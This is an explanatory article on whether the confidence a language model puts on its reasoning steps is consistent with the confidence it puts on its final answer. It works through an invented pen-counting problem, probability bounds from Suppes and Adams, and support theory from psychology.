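# Coherence between step-level and answer-level probabilities in language model reasoning

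## What step probabilities and answer probabilities are

When a language model solves a problem in steps, a step probability is an estimate of how likely one step is to be right, and an answer probability is an estimate of how likely the final answer is to be right. These probabilities constrain each other because the steps and the answer belong to the same piece of reasoning. They are coherent if at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them.

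Take a short problem. Ana buys 5 boxes of 12 pens, gives away a quarter of the pens and packs the rest in bags of 9. How many bags does she fill? A model writes three steps and puts a percentage on each:

1. 5 × 12 = 60, so Ana has 60 pens. (90%)
2. A quarter of 60 is 15, so 45 pens remain. (80%)
3. 45 ÷ 9 = 5, so she fills 5 bags. (95%)

It then gives the answer, 5 bags, with 75%.

Whether these four numbers are consistent depends on what the step percentages refer to. If the 95% is the chance that the reasoning has reached the right answer after the last step, it describes the same event as the 75%, and the two conflict. If each step percentage is instead the chance that the step is right given that the earlier steps are right, then all three steps are right with probability 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68. The numbers are then consistent, because the remaining 0.07 can come from solutions that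 contain an error but still reach 5.

### Chains of thought and their steps

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) produced such chains by showing models a few worked examples (eight for most arithmetic tests) with a few sentences of reasoning before each answer. This more than doubled the scores of the largest models they tested on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Later "reasoning models" are trained to write long chains that include second thoughts, checks and abandoned attempts.

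A chain can reach the right answer even when some of its steps are wrong. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains with correct answers and found two that had reached them by coincidence. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had people annotate correct-answer solutions from a newer mathematics model in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. A substantial share of these solutions contained faulty steps, and the share grew with the difficulty of the problems.

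What counts as one step depends mostly on formatting. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to put each step on its own line. Zhang and colleagues split solutions at blank lines. A prompt in *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) tells the model to "break down the problem into K steps" itself and rate each one. The choice affects any arithmetic done on the scores, because a chain with more steps has more numbers to combine. Step 2 of the pen problem, for example, could be split into two steps, one for the quarter and one for the subtraction.

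### Three things a step probability can mean

An example with invented counts helps keep the meanings apart. Suppose a model attempts the pen problem 1,000 times and a grader marks every line. Step 1 is correct in 900 attempts. Step 2 is also correct in 720 of those 900, and step 3 is also correct in 684 of those 720. Another 66 attempts contain an error but still end at 5 because a later line corrects it, so 750 attempts give the correct answer.

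| What the step probability refers to | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The step is correct, taken by itself | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| The step is correct, given that all earlier steps are | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| The reasoning will reach the right answer from here | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

**The step is correct, taken by itself.** Here the grader accepts whatever number the previous step produced. If step 1 gives 56 pens and step 2 takes a quarter off 56 to get 42, step 2 passes even if 56 is wrong. Suppose that, in 1,000 attempts, step 1 passes 900 times, step 2 passes 770 times (including 50 with a wrong first step), and step 3 passes 880 times. Multiplying 0.90, 0.77 and 0.88 gives 0.61, but all three steps are correct in 684 attempts. The product is too low because the steps are not independent, and attempts that begin well tend to continue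 well. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give an extreme case. Suppose two steps both succeed exactly when one fair coin lands heads. Each has probability 0.5, so the product is 0.25, but both succeed half the time. If the second step succeeds on tails instead, the product is still 0.25, but the two never succeed together.

This meaning may also not be well defined after a mistake. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, argue that later steps inherit an error, so it is unclear what it means for one of them to be correct individually. They label the whole solution up to a given step, never a step in isolation. Zhang and colleagues delete every step after the first wrong one from their training data. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) says that the literature had no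 formal definition of step correctness. It treats everything after a wrong step as wrong, but acknowledges that other labellers may do otherwise.

A step probability can be the probability that **the step is correct, given that all earlier steps are**. The numbers first given for the pen problem are of this kind, so they can be multiplied: 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684, exactly the share of attempts without a mistake. This follows from the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which holds however strongly the steps depend on each other. The answer probability is higher, at 0.75, because 66 attempts made a mistake but still reached the correct answer.

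Much of the work on process reward models, which score each step of a written solution, relies on this meaning, sometimes without saying so. Lightman and colleagues had people label solutions only up to the first incorrect step, so their model learned to recognize a correct step when all earlier steps are correct. They then scored a whole solution by multiplying its step probabilities, and took the product as the probability that every step is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantities to locate the first error. The probability that the first error is at step j is the probability that step j is wrong, times the probabilities that each earlier step is right. For the pen problem, this gives 0.10 for step 1, 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 for step 2, and 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.036 for step 3. These probabilities and the 0.684 probability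 of no error add up to 1.

**The reasoning will reach the right answer from here.** Of the 900 attempts with a correct first step, 738 end at 5, so the value after step 1 is 0.82. After two correct steps it is 684 out of 720, or 0.95, and after three it is 1. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines this value as the probability of a correct final answer given the problem and all steps so far. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they usually have a model continue N times from the same point, count the K continuations that succeed, and use K/N as the estimate. The paper's training data use N = 16, which gives only a rough estimate. If the true value is 0.82, K lands between 12 and 15 in about four runs out of five, giving estimates from 0.75 to 0.94.

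Multiplying these values is a mistake because the 0.82 after step 1 already includes the chance that steps 2 and 3 go well. Multiplying it by the 0.95 after step 2 counts the risk of an error in step 3 twice. The product in the table, 0.78, is not the probability of anything in the example. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about scores estimated from continuations, and recommend using the last step's score for the whole solution.

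These values also do not measure whether the step itself is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) illustrates how a wrong step can score high because the model later corrects itself, while a correct step can score low because the model later makes a mistake. A weak model will lower the score even when every step so far is correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore call a model trained on such estimates a "value model", because it predicts future success, and use "process reward model" only for one that evaluates the current step. Other researchers use one name for both, so a published "step score" may be either.

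Prompts can also blur the meanings. The one in *Mind the Generation Process* asks for the confidence "that this step is correct" without specifying whether the model should assume the earlier steps are correct. A prompt in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) asks for the probability that an unfinished chain will lead to an answer that passes a strict checker. But its scale rates the reasoning so far, reserving 0% for a fatal flaw and 100% for flawless logic. A model that follows this scale closely could still return a number that is neither the probability that the answer will pass nor the probability that the reasoning so far is correct.

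### Four ways of getting a number out of a model

Researchers use a readout to obtain a probability for each claim a model makes, because the claims do not come with one. The four common readouts measure different things.

The most direct measure of answer probability is the probability the model gives to the answer tokens. *CoRA* (2026), which works with multiple-choice questions, lets the model write its reasoning and answer, then goes back to the point just before the answer letter and compares the probabilities the model gives to each possible letter. These are the chances of the model writing each letter after the preceding text, and they indicate correctness only if the letters the model is more likely to write are also more likely to be correct. Free-form answers are harder to score because different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first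 US president", compete for probability. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give that example as the reason for showing the model lettered options.

The preceding text also strongly affects the score. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question sets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them, although the share of correct answers was the same. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability of the eventual answer through the chains of thought of a model that reasons about images, and found that it rose at much the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. Since a chain of thought is itself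 a long preceding text, a high probability at its end may mean little more than that the answer follows from what the model has just written.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), a readout of whether an answer is correct. The model first proposes an answer. A new prompt then contains the question, the proposed answer and an instruction to judge the answer true or false, and P(True) is the probability of the token for "true". Paraphrase affects this readout less because the verdict is a single token. Gadetsky and colleagues apply the same idea to steps by placing a plus or minus sign after each one and reading the probability of each sign. P(True) depends on how well the model checks answers, though, and Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to rate their own samples as plausible. They also distinguished P(True) from P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability that the model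 will answer a question correctly, without reference to a particular answer. In the pen problem, the correct value of P(IK) is 0.75, the success rate of a fresh attempt, while a perfect checker would give the answer 5 a P(True) of 1 because that answer is correct.

A stated percentage is the number a model writes when someone asks for one. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model its own full response and asks for a score from 0 to 100. This takes little computation and no access to the model's internals. It is also the most flexible readout, since a prompt can describe any event, including "step 3 is correct, assuming steps 1 and 2 are". But the written number may not reflect whatever made the model choose its answer. When Kim and Kang gave models ready-made answers to rate, the stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones,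 and it changed with how a correct answer was written. The numbers also bunch together. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a conventional model choosing among ten confidence bands on trivia questions put more than 80% of its answers into the two highest. A reasoning model built on the same base used a wider range.

The remaining readout is agreement among repeated samples. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, sample 16 responses to a question, have a model group those that mean the same, and take the share of responses in a group as the confidence in that answer. The answer 5 in the pen problem gets 0.75 this way. The method needs only the model's outputs, but repeated sampling multiplies the computation. It also assumes, as Matta and colleagues state, that the spread of the samples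 matches the model's uncertainty about the world, although that spread comes from random draws during generation. A model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1 in its wrong answer. The method is hard to apply to single steps because two attempts seldom divide the work in the same way. Sampling repeated continuations from a fixed point estimates the chance of success from there, not the correctness of the step.

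A step probability from one readout and an answer probability from another may disagree for reasons unrelated to the reasoning.

### Coherence and calibration

Most research on model confidence is about calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if a fraction p of the claims it gives probability p are true. For example, eight in ten of the claims it gives probability 0.8 should be true. Coherence is only about whether the probabilities are consistent with each other, regardless of which claims are true. Unlike calibration, it can therefore be checked without an answer key.

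A calibrated forecaster can be incoherent. A forecaster that gives 0.75 to every final answer in the 1,000 attempts at the pen problem is perfectly calibrated, because 750 of the answers are right. But it can't distinguish good attempts from bad ones, which is why Matta and colleagues use a constant forecaster of this kind as their first objection to calibration as a sole standard. It is also incoherent, because it gives 0.75 to both 5 and 6, and the probabilities of two mutually exclusive answers can't sum to 1.5. Its calibration also depends on the set of cases, since on the 250 wrong attempts alone, every forecast is off by 0.75.

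A forecaster can be coherent and still be wrong on every question. Suppose it is asked for the capitals of a hundred countries and each time gives 0.95 to a city that is not the capital. For Australia, it gives Sydney 0.95 and Canberra 0.05, and for Turkey, it gives Istanbul 0.95 and Ankara 0.05. These probabilities are coherent because they sum to 1 for each country and fit in a single distribution. But none of the hundred claims at 0.95 is true, whereas about 95 would be true if the forecaster were calibrated.

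When a model's probabilities are incoherent, the problem may be in the model or in how the probabilities were measured. Matta and colleagues note that a violation found by sampling shows only that the model lacks coherent beliefs, or that the samples don't reveal its beliefs, or both. Passing a coherence test can also be misleading, because a model that gives nearly everything a probability close to 1 satisfies the product rule almost automatically (1 × 1 = 1).

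## What probability theory requires of a chain of steps

The product rule for two steps comes straight from the definition of conditional probability. P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), so multiplying it by P(A) gives back P(A and B). To add a third step, treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the rule again:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

By the chain rule, each further step multiplies the probability of the chain by the probability of that step given everything before it. The rule requires only that every condition has a probability above zero.

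A plain product drops the conditions from the chain rule and multiplies P(A), P(B) and P(C). The two agree if each step is as likely to be right when all earlier steps are right as it is overall. Independence guarantees this, but steps in a chain of thought are seldom independent, because the model bases each one on the text of the earlier ones. Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities is therefore justified only if there is reason to think the steps are close to independent. Lin and colleagues suggest that the plain product may be a useful approximation for short chains, or for systems that verify steps independently or keep their contexts separate.

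### When the dependence is unknown

Suppose each of two steps, considered on its own, has a 0.9 probability of being right. In 100 attempts, each step is wrong 10 times. If both steps are wrong in the same 10 attempts, 90 attempts contain no error. If they are wrong in different attempts, only 80 do. The probability that both steps are right is therefore between 0.8 and 0.9, and we can't narrow that range without knowing how the steps depend on each other.

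For any two steps with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the lower limit is p₁ + p₂ − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the upper limit is the smaller of p₁ and p₂. The correlation ρ between the two outcomes fixes the position within these limits:

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both steps at 0.9, each square root is 0.3, so the formula becomes 0.81 + 0.09ρ. Independent steps have ρ = 0, which gives 0.81. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.855, and a correlation of 1 gives 0.9. The lower limit of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.11, the most negative value possible for two events with probability 0.9. The plain product is close to the bottom of the range, since negative dependence can lower the true value by at most 0.01, while positive dependence can raise it by up to 0.09.

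### How far a plain product can be off

This problem remains even when each step is well calibrated, as Lin and colleagues prove with the shared coin described earlier. A forecaster that gives each step a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the product, 0.25, is too low when both steps succeed on heads and too high when one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

They also derive a formula for the error of the plain product. In it, pₖ is the probability that step k is right by itself, and qₖ is the probability that it is right given that all earlier steps are. The error is a sum with one term for every step after the first. The term for step k is the gap qₖ − pₖ, multiplied by the q's of all earlier steps and the p's of all later ones.

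In the 1,000 attempts at the pen problem, the three steps had probabilities of 0.90, 0.77 and 0.88 by themselves, and conditional probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95. The plain product of the first set is 0.610, which is 0.074 below the true probability of 0.684. Step 2 contributes 0.90 × (0.80 − 0.77) × 0.88 ≈ 0.024 to this error, and step 3 contributes 0.90 × 0.80 × (0.95 − 0.88) ≈ 0.050. Because every multiplier is at most 1, the error can't exceed the sum of the gaps between the two sets of probabilities, which here is 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.10.

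Each gap depends in turn on a correlation:

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √((1 − R) / R)

Here R is the probability that all steps before step k are right, and ρₖ is the correlation between that event and step k being right. In the pen problem, ρ is about 0.21 for step 2 and 0.35 for step 3. The last square root is 0.33 when R is 0.9, 1 when R is 0.5, and 3 when R is 0.1. The same correlation therefore produces a larger gap late in a long chain, when few attempts are still free of errors. Lin and colleagues calculate that, for 20 steps that each have a 0.9 chance of being right if all earlier steps are right, a constant correlation of about 0.13 raises the limit on the error to 1. A limit of 1 is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than that, but the exact formula still holds.

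When these correlations are positive, the plain product is too low. They are likely to be positive in reasoning, because one mistake tends to cause others. If a product of stated confidences is far too high, positive dependence between the steps can't be the reason, and the confidences themselves need checking.

Stated confidences vary from one attempt to the next, while pₖ is an average over all attempts. Suppose half of a set of two-step problems are easy, and both steps are always right. In the other half, each step is right half the time, independently of the other. One forecaster gives 1 to each step of an easy problem and 0.5 to each step of a hard one. Its products, 1 and 0.25, are the correct probabilities that both steps are right. Another forecaster gives 0.75 to every step. It is also calibrated, but its product is always 0.56, while the share of problems with two correct steps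 is 0.625. Over the whole set, the steps are dependent because they share a difficulty level, and only the first forecaster's confidences account for this.

The definition of a successful step also matters. The coin example labels each step by its own local goal. Lin and colleagues compare this with a "survival" label, which counts a step as a success only if the work so far can still lead to overall success. When step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, heads guarantees that step 2 will fail. Step 1 therefore never counts as a success under the survival label, and giving it a probability of 0.5 is no longer calibrated. They conclude that survival labels remove the problem but can't be observed while the work is under way.

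Survival labels stop calibrated forecasts from giving products that are too high on average, but the products can still be too low. In the arrangement where both steps succeed on heads, the survival labels are the same as the local ones. A forecast of 0.5 remains calibrated for each step, and the product is still 0.25, although the true probability that both steps succeed is 0.5. Any chain that is alive after step 2 was also alive after step 1, so multiplying the forecasts counts the early risk twice.

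### Why doubts add up at most

The limits for two steps are a special case of a rule about valid arguments, in which the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. The doubt about a claim is 1 minus its probability. In a valid argument, the doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises. The philosopher Patrick Suppes proved in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* (1966) that if the doubt about each of n premises is at most ε, the conclusion has a probability of at least 1 − nε. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the version for unequal doubts as the first main result in Ernest Adams's probability logic, and credits it to Suppes.

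Since true premises guarantee a true conclusion, the conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the premises' individual probabilities of being false, because the sum counts cases with two false premises twice, cases with three false premises three times, and so on.

If five steps each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, so a conclusion that follows from them has a probability of at least 0.75. If the steps are independent, or if each 0.95 is conditional on the earlier steps being right, the probability that all five are right is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774.

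No rule that uses only the premise probabilities can improve on the floor of 0.75. Suppes shows this by constructing a sequence in which at most one premise is false. Premise 1 is false with probability 0.05. If it is true, premise 2 is false with probability 0.05 / 0.95, and if it is false, premise 2 is certainly true. Continuing in this way makes each of the five premises false in 5% of cases, with no two false together, so all five are true in exactly 75% of cases. In a chain of thought, this would mean that an error in any one step guarantees that the other four are right, which is unrealistic. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, also point out that the worst cases need extreme dependence, and that independence is an empirical assumption that logic alone can't justify.

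The floor can be higher if the conclusion doesn't need every premise. Adams and Levine consider three premises with a doubt of 0.1 each and the conclusion that at least two of them are true. The three doubts add up to 0.3, but the doubt about this conclusion can't exceed 0.15. If the premises are independent, it is 0.028.

The refined rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives every premise a weight. The weight is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group of premises that includes the premise, has no superfluous members and would break the argument if removed. A premise that belongs to no such group has weight 0, so the steps of an abandoned attempt, which reasoning models often leave in their chains, add nothing to the doubt about the answer. If a model instead derives the same result by two methods, each with a doubt of 0.1, each method has weight ½ and the guaranteed limit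 on the doubt about the result is still 0.1. That limit would fall to 0.01 if errors in the two methods were independent, but a model that misreads the problem may well misread it both times.

### The lottery and the preface

With enough premises, the guarantee disappears. The standard illustration is the philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the claim that a given ticket will lose has probability 0.999. The claim that all the tickets will lose is certainly false, even though it seems reasonable to believe that each one will lose and to conclude that they all will. Each of the 1,000 claims has a 0.001 probability of being false, and these probabilities add up to 1, so the lower bound on the probability that all the claims are true is 0. The actual probability is also 0, because one ticket must win.

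The preface paradox is closer to a long chain of thought. An author has checked and believes every claim in a book, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. All of these beliefs seem reasonable, although they can't all be true. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, each with probability 0.99. The probability that every claim is true is only about 0.05, so the author can be confident in each claim and almost equally confident that at least one is false, although an error isn't certain as it is in the lottery.

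Neither case is a paradox for probabilities, which remain consistent. The problem comes from accepting every claim above some threshold and then treating all the accepted claims as jointly true. A reader who does this with a chain of thought may accept 14 steps that each have probability 0.95 given the earlier ones, even though the probability that all 14 are right is 0.49. Suppes finds the same idea in the common-sense suspicion of arguments that "depend on many premises", even when their logic seems impeccable.

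Language models often infer that two claims are probably both true because each is probably true. This inference is invalid, since two independent claims with probability 0.6 each have a joint probability of 0.36. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on it in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. In plain questions about two people attending the same event, the models correctly rejected the inference 52% of the time on average. When the questions were about one person doing two things, the average fell to 39%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 96% to 56%. The researchers turned off chain of thought wherever they could. Many models favored "yes" or "no" regardless of the question, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model understands the rule.

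### Why inference moves count as premises

The sum rule applies to valid arguments, and a chain of thought may not be valid. Every line can be true even when an inference from one line to the next is wrong. If Ana's five boxes hold 12 pens in total, the line "5 × 12 = 60" is still correct arithmetic, but it no longer follows that Ana has 60 pens. To apply the rule, we have to add each inference as a separate premise, such as "if there are 5 boxes of 12 pens, Ana has 60 pens".

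Including the moves between claims can lower the floor a great deal. Suppose three written claims have probability 0.99 each, and the three moves connecting them have probability 0.90 each. The claims alone give a floor of 0.97. With the moves included, the total doubt is 0.03 + 0.30 = 0.33, so the floor is 0.67. A step probability that covers only the written claim therefore omits part of the risk, and perhaps most of it when the arithmetic is easy and the problem is hard to interpret.

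Suppes distinguishes two ways to attach a probability to a move from B to A. The first is to use the probability of "if B then A", which in elementary logic is true whenever B is false or A is true. If this statement and B each have a probability of at least 0.95, A has a probability of at least 0.90. The second is to use the conditional probability of A given B. If this conditional probability and the probability of B are each at least 0.95, A has a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025.

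The difference is small here but can be large when B is unlikely. If B has probability 0.1, "if B then A" has a probability of at least 0.9 even when the probability of A given B is 0, because the statement counts as true whenever B is false. The chain rule requires the conditional probability, and the probability of "if B then A" cannot replace it.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, extends the sum rule to the probabilities that language models give to chains of derived claims. Each step uses the previous claim and up to m side premises, each with a doubt of at most ε. The model's probabilities may also violate the sum rule by up to δ at each step. After n steps, the doubt about the last claim is at most the doubt about the first one plus n(mε + δ). For example, if the first claim has a doubt of 0.05 and each of five steps adds one side premise with a doubt of 0.02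 and a violation of up to 0.01, the doubt about the last claim is at most 0.05 + 5 × (0.02 + 0.01) = 0.20.

### Right answers reached through wrong steps

So far the answer has been right because the steps were right, but a faulty chain can also end at the right answer. Assume that the answer is right whenever all the steps are, counting the inference moves and the writing of the answer itself among them. Then:

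P(answer right) = P(all steps right) + P(some step wrong) × P(answer right given that some step is wrong)

If the probability that all five steps are right is 0.774, the probability that at least one is wrong is 0.226. If three in ten faulty chains still reach the right answer, the probability of a right answer is 0.774 + 0.226 × 0.3 ≈ 0.842. In the pen problem, 66 of 316 faulty attempts reached the right answer, a recovery rate of 0.21.

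The recovery rate depends on the type of question. If a faulty chain is no better than a random guess, it still gets half of yes-or-no questions right, which would raise the probability of a correct answer from 0.774 to 0.887. With four options, the probability would be 0.830. When the answer is a large number that the model has to calculate, lucky guesses are rare and most recoveries come from corrections.

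The same term explains why the sum rule gives only a lower bound. Suppes derives P(A) ≥ P(A given B) × P(B) from a formula that also includes the cases where B is false but A is still true. He drops those cases because they can only add to the total. Dragonevskiy states that a model that is overconfident in a derived claim is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets on which it loses whatever happens. Such a Dutch book requires an upper bound on the claim's probability, which the premises of a valid argument do not supply by themselves.

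### Which pairs of numbers are incoherent

The table shows which values are possible under each meaning of a step probability when a model gives 0.95 to each of five steps.

| What each 0.95 refers to | All five steps right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| The step is right, given that all earlier steps are | 0.774 | 0.774 to 1 |
| The step is right by itself, steps independent | 0.774 | 0.774 to 1 |
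| The step is right by itself, dependence unknown | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.75 to 1 |
| The reasoning will reach the right answer from here | At most 0.95 | 0.95 |

An answer probability of 0.60 is incoherent under all four meanings. An answer probability of 0.76 is coherent only if each 0.95 describes a step by itself and the steps may depend on each other.

An answer probability of 0.95 also fits every row, even though it is well above the product of 0.774. With conditional step probabilities, it implies that 78% of faulty chains still reach the right answer. That may be hard to believe for a long calculation, but the probabilities are consistent, so checking it requires counting outcomes. An answer probability of exactly 0.774 is coherent too, and implies that a faulty chain never reaches the right answer. Setting the answer probability equal to the product to make a model's numbers agree builds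 in that assumption.

In some tasks, a result with any wrong step is wrong by definition. If a grader accepts a proof only when every line is right, the probability that a five-step proof is accepted equals the probability that all five steps are right. Five conditional step probabilities of 0.95 multiply to about 0.77, so an overall probability of 0.95 is incoherent with them.

Probabilities from different moments can also look incoherent when they are not. In a similar puzzle that Suppes discusses, a man named Jones has probability r of living another fifteen years given that he is between 50 and 60, and probability s given that he is between 55 and 65. If he is in both age ranges, he seems to have two different chances of survival. Suppes replies that r and s don't contradict each other because they belong to separate probability distributions, each conditional on different evidence.

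A model might give step 1 a probability of 0.95 right after writing it, identify a mistake in it during step 4, and then give the answer 0.40. The limits in the table also don't apply here, because the two probabilities are based on different amounts of text. A separate rule about expected changes in confidence relates probabilities given at different times. To test a model against the table, a researcher has to ask for all the probabilities after the same text, such as the full solution.

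## Support theory: how people judge a whole and its parts

When people estimate the probability of an event and of the separate cases that make it up, their estimates for the cases often add up to more than their estimate for the event. Psychologists call this pattern subadditivity. In one experiment, people put the probability that a death in the United States is from natural causes at 58%. Other participants gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes, which add up to 73%. The three cases don't overlap and cover every natural death, so the total should also have been 58%. Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed an explanation for subadditivity in *Support Theory*.

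### Probabilities of descriptions

In support theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, called hypotheses. "Death due to an accident" and "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" are two hypotheses about the same event, but a person may give them different probabilities. This violates probability theory, in which an event has the same probability however it is described.

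Each hypothesis A has a degree of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. According to Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, this may come from data, such as a homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how closely Jim resembles a typical engineering student. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

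P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory also assumes that support grows as a description becomes more detailed. If A covers two exclusive cases, A₁ and A₂, then:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Listing the cases gives at least as much support as naming the whole, and evaluating each case separately gives at least as much total support as evaluating the list. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, compare this to a coastline, which measures longer on a more detailed map.

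### Why two add up to one and three do not

For two complementary hypotheses, the formula gives s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) and s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)). These add up to 1 whatever the support values are.

With three exclusive hypotheses, A, B and C, a person who judges A compares it with "not A", which packs B and C into a single description. Packing can only reduce support, so s(not A) is at most s(B) + s(C). The judged probability of A is therefore at least s(A) / (s(A) + s(B) + s(C)). The same holds for B and C, and these three lower limits add up to 1. The three judged probabilities therefore add up to at least 1, and to more than 1 if packing reduces support in any comparison. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) applies the same reasoning to five Oscar nominees.

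Suppose a car won't start because of its battery, starter or fuel pump. A mechanic's support for these causes is 6, 4 and 2, and packing two of them into one hypothesis halves their total support.

| Cause | Its support | Support for "not this cause" | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 6 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Starter | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Fuel pump | 2 | 5 | 0.29 |

The judged probabilities add up to about 1.45. Without the loss from packing, they would be 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. But the mechanic's probabilities for a cause and its complement always add up to 1. For example, the battery gets 0.67 and "not the battery" gets 3 / (3 + 6) = 0.33. The incoherence appears only when someone also asks about the starter and the fuel pump separately, because their probabilities add up to 0.79 instead of 0.33.

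If the question names the alternatives as "the starter or the fuel pump", their joint support might rise from 3 to 4.5, which would raise their judged probability to 0.43 and lower the battery's to 0.57. Psychologists call this change of description unpacking.

### Doctors, students and search planners

Redelmeier and colleagues tested both predictions with the case of a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Fifty-two expert physicians at Tel Aviv University each judged the probability of one of four outcomes. The average probabilities were 14% for dying in the hospital, 26% for leaving the hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years, which add up to 164%. If each physician's probabilities were coherent, the averages over randomly assigned groups would add up to about 100%, even if the physicians disagreed with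 each other.

Another possible explanation is that people overrate whatever possibility a question asks about. To test this, the researchers asked 149 medical students in Toronto about the same patient. Half judged the probability that he would survive his hospital stay, and half the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If people generally overrated the possibility they were asked about, this total would have been above 100% too, although this compares students with experts.

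The description still affects people's judgments when their numbers must add up to 100%. In another experiment, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford assessed a young woman with abdominal pain. Half divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others' list added three diagnoses, including appendicitis. On average, "none of the above" received 50% on the short list, but the possibilities it covered received a total of 69% on the long one. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Each set of averages can be coherent by itself, but no single probability distribution fits both.

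Some psychologists argue that such errors arise because experimenters choose unrepresentative questions, and that people judge well in environments they have learned from. Koehler (1998), in *Probability Judgement in Three-category Classification Learning*, tested this by having sixteen people learn to diagnose three strains of flu from the symptoms of 240 fictional patients. They then estimated what percentage of patients with each combination of symptoms had each strain. Their average estimates followed the true percentages closely, with a correlation of 0.93, but the estimates for the three strains still added up to 120% on average.

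Unpacking a hypothesis can have little effect on its judged probability when the same people judge it before and after. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, asked 32 experienced search-and-rescue planners about a fictional missing hunter. Those who considered five ways he could have left the search area raised their average probability that he had left from 0.19 to 0.22. Across the experiment, only 11 planners raised their estimate of a hypothesis after unpacking it, but most gave its parts a higher total than they had first given the whole.

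### Implicit and explicit subadditivity

The gap between 58% and 73% in the cause-of-death study combines two effects. Implicit subadditivity is the increase in support when a description lists cases instead of naming the whole. Explicit subadditivity is the further increase when people evaluate the cases separately instead of as a list. To distinguish the two effects, an experiment needs separate conditions for the whole, the list and the individual cases.

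The 1994 version of the theory included only implicit subadditivity. It assumed that the support for a list of exclusive cases equals the sum of their separate supports. Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky relaxed this assumption in 1997 by allowing the list to have less support than the sum. In the car example, the starter and the fuel pump have support 3 when packed into one description, 4.5 when listed together, and a total of 6 when judged separately.

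Even if the list had the full support of 6, its judged probability would be 6 / (6 + 6) = 0.50, below the total of 0.79 for its parts. This is because packing the battery and the fuel pump into one alternative reduces their support when the mechanic judges the starter by itself, whereas the only alternative to the list is the battery, which keeps its full support. A gap between a list and its parts is therefore not enough to show explicit subadditivity of support.

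One of Rottenstreich and Tversky's tests of implicit subadditivity used a criminal trial. People thought the trial was more likely to end in "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to "not result in a guilty verdict". The list may have reminded them of a hung jury, which they might otherwise have overlooked. Listing can also draw attention to possibilities people already have in mind. The effect appeared again when the researchers split homicide into killings by acquaintances and by strangers. But *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) points out that Rottenstreich and Tversky found the effect in only two of the three cases where they predicted it.

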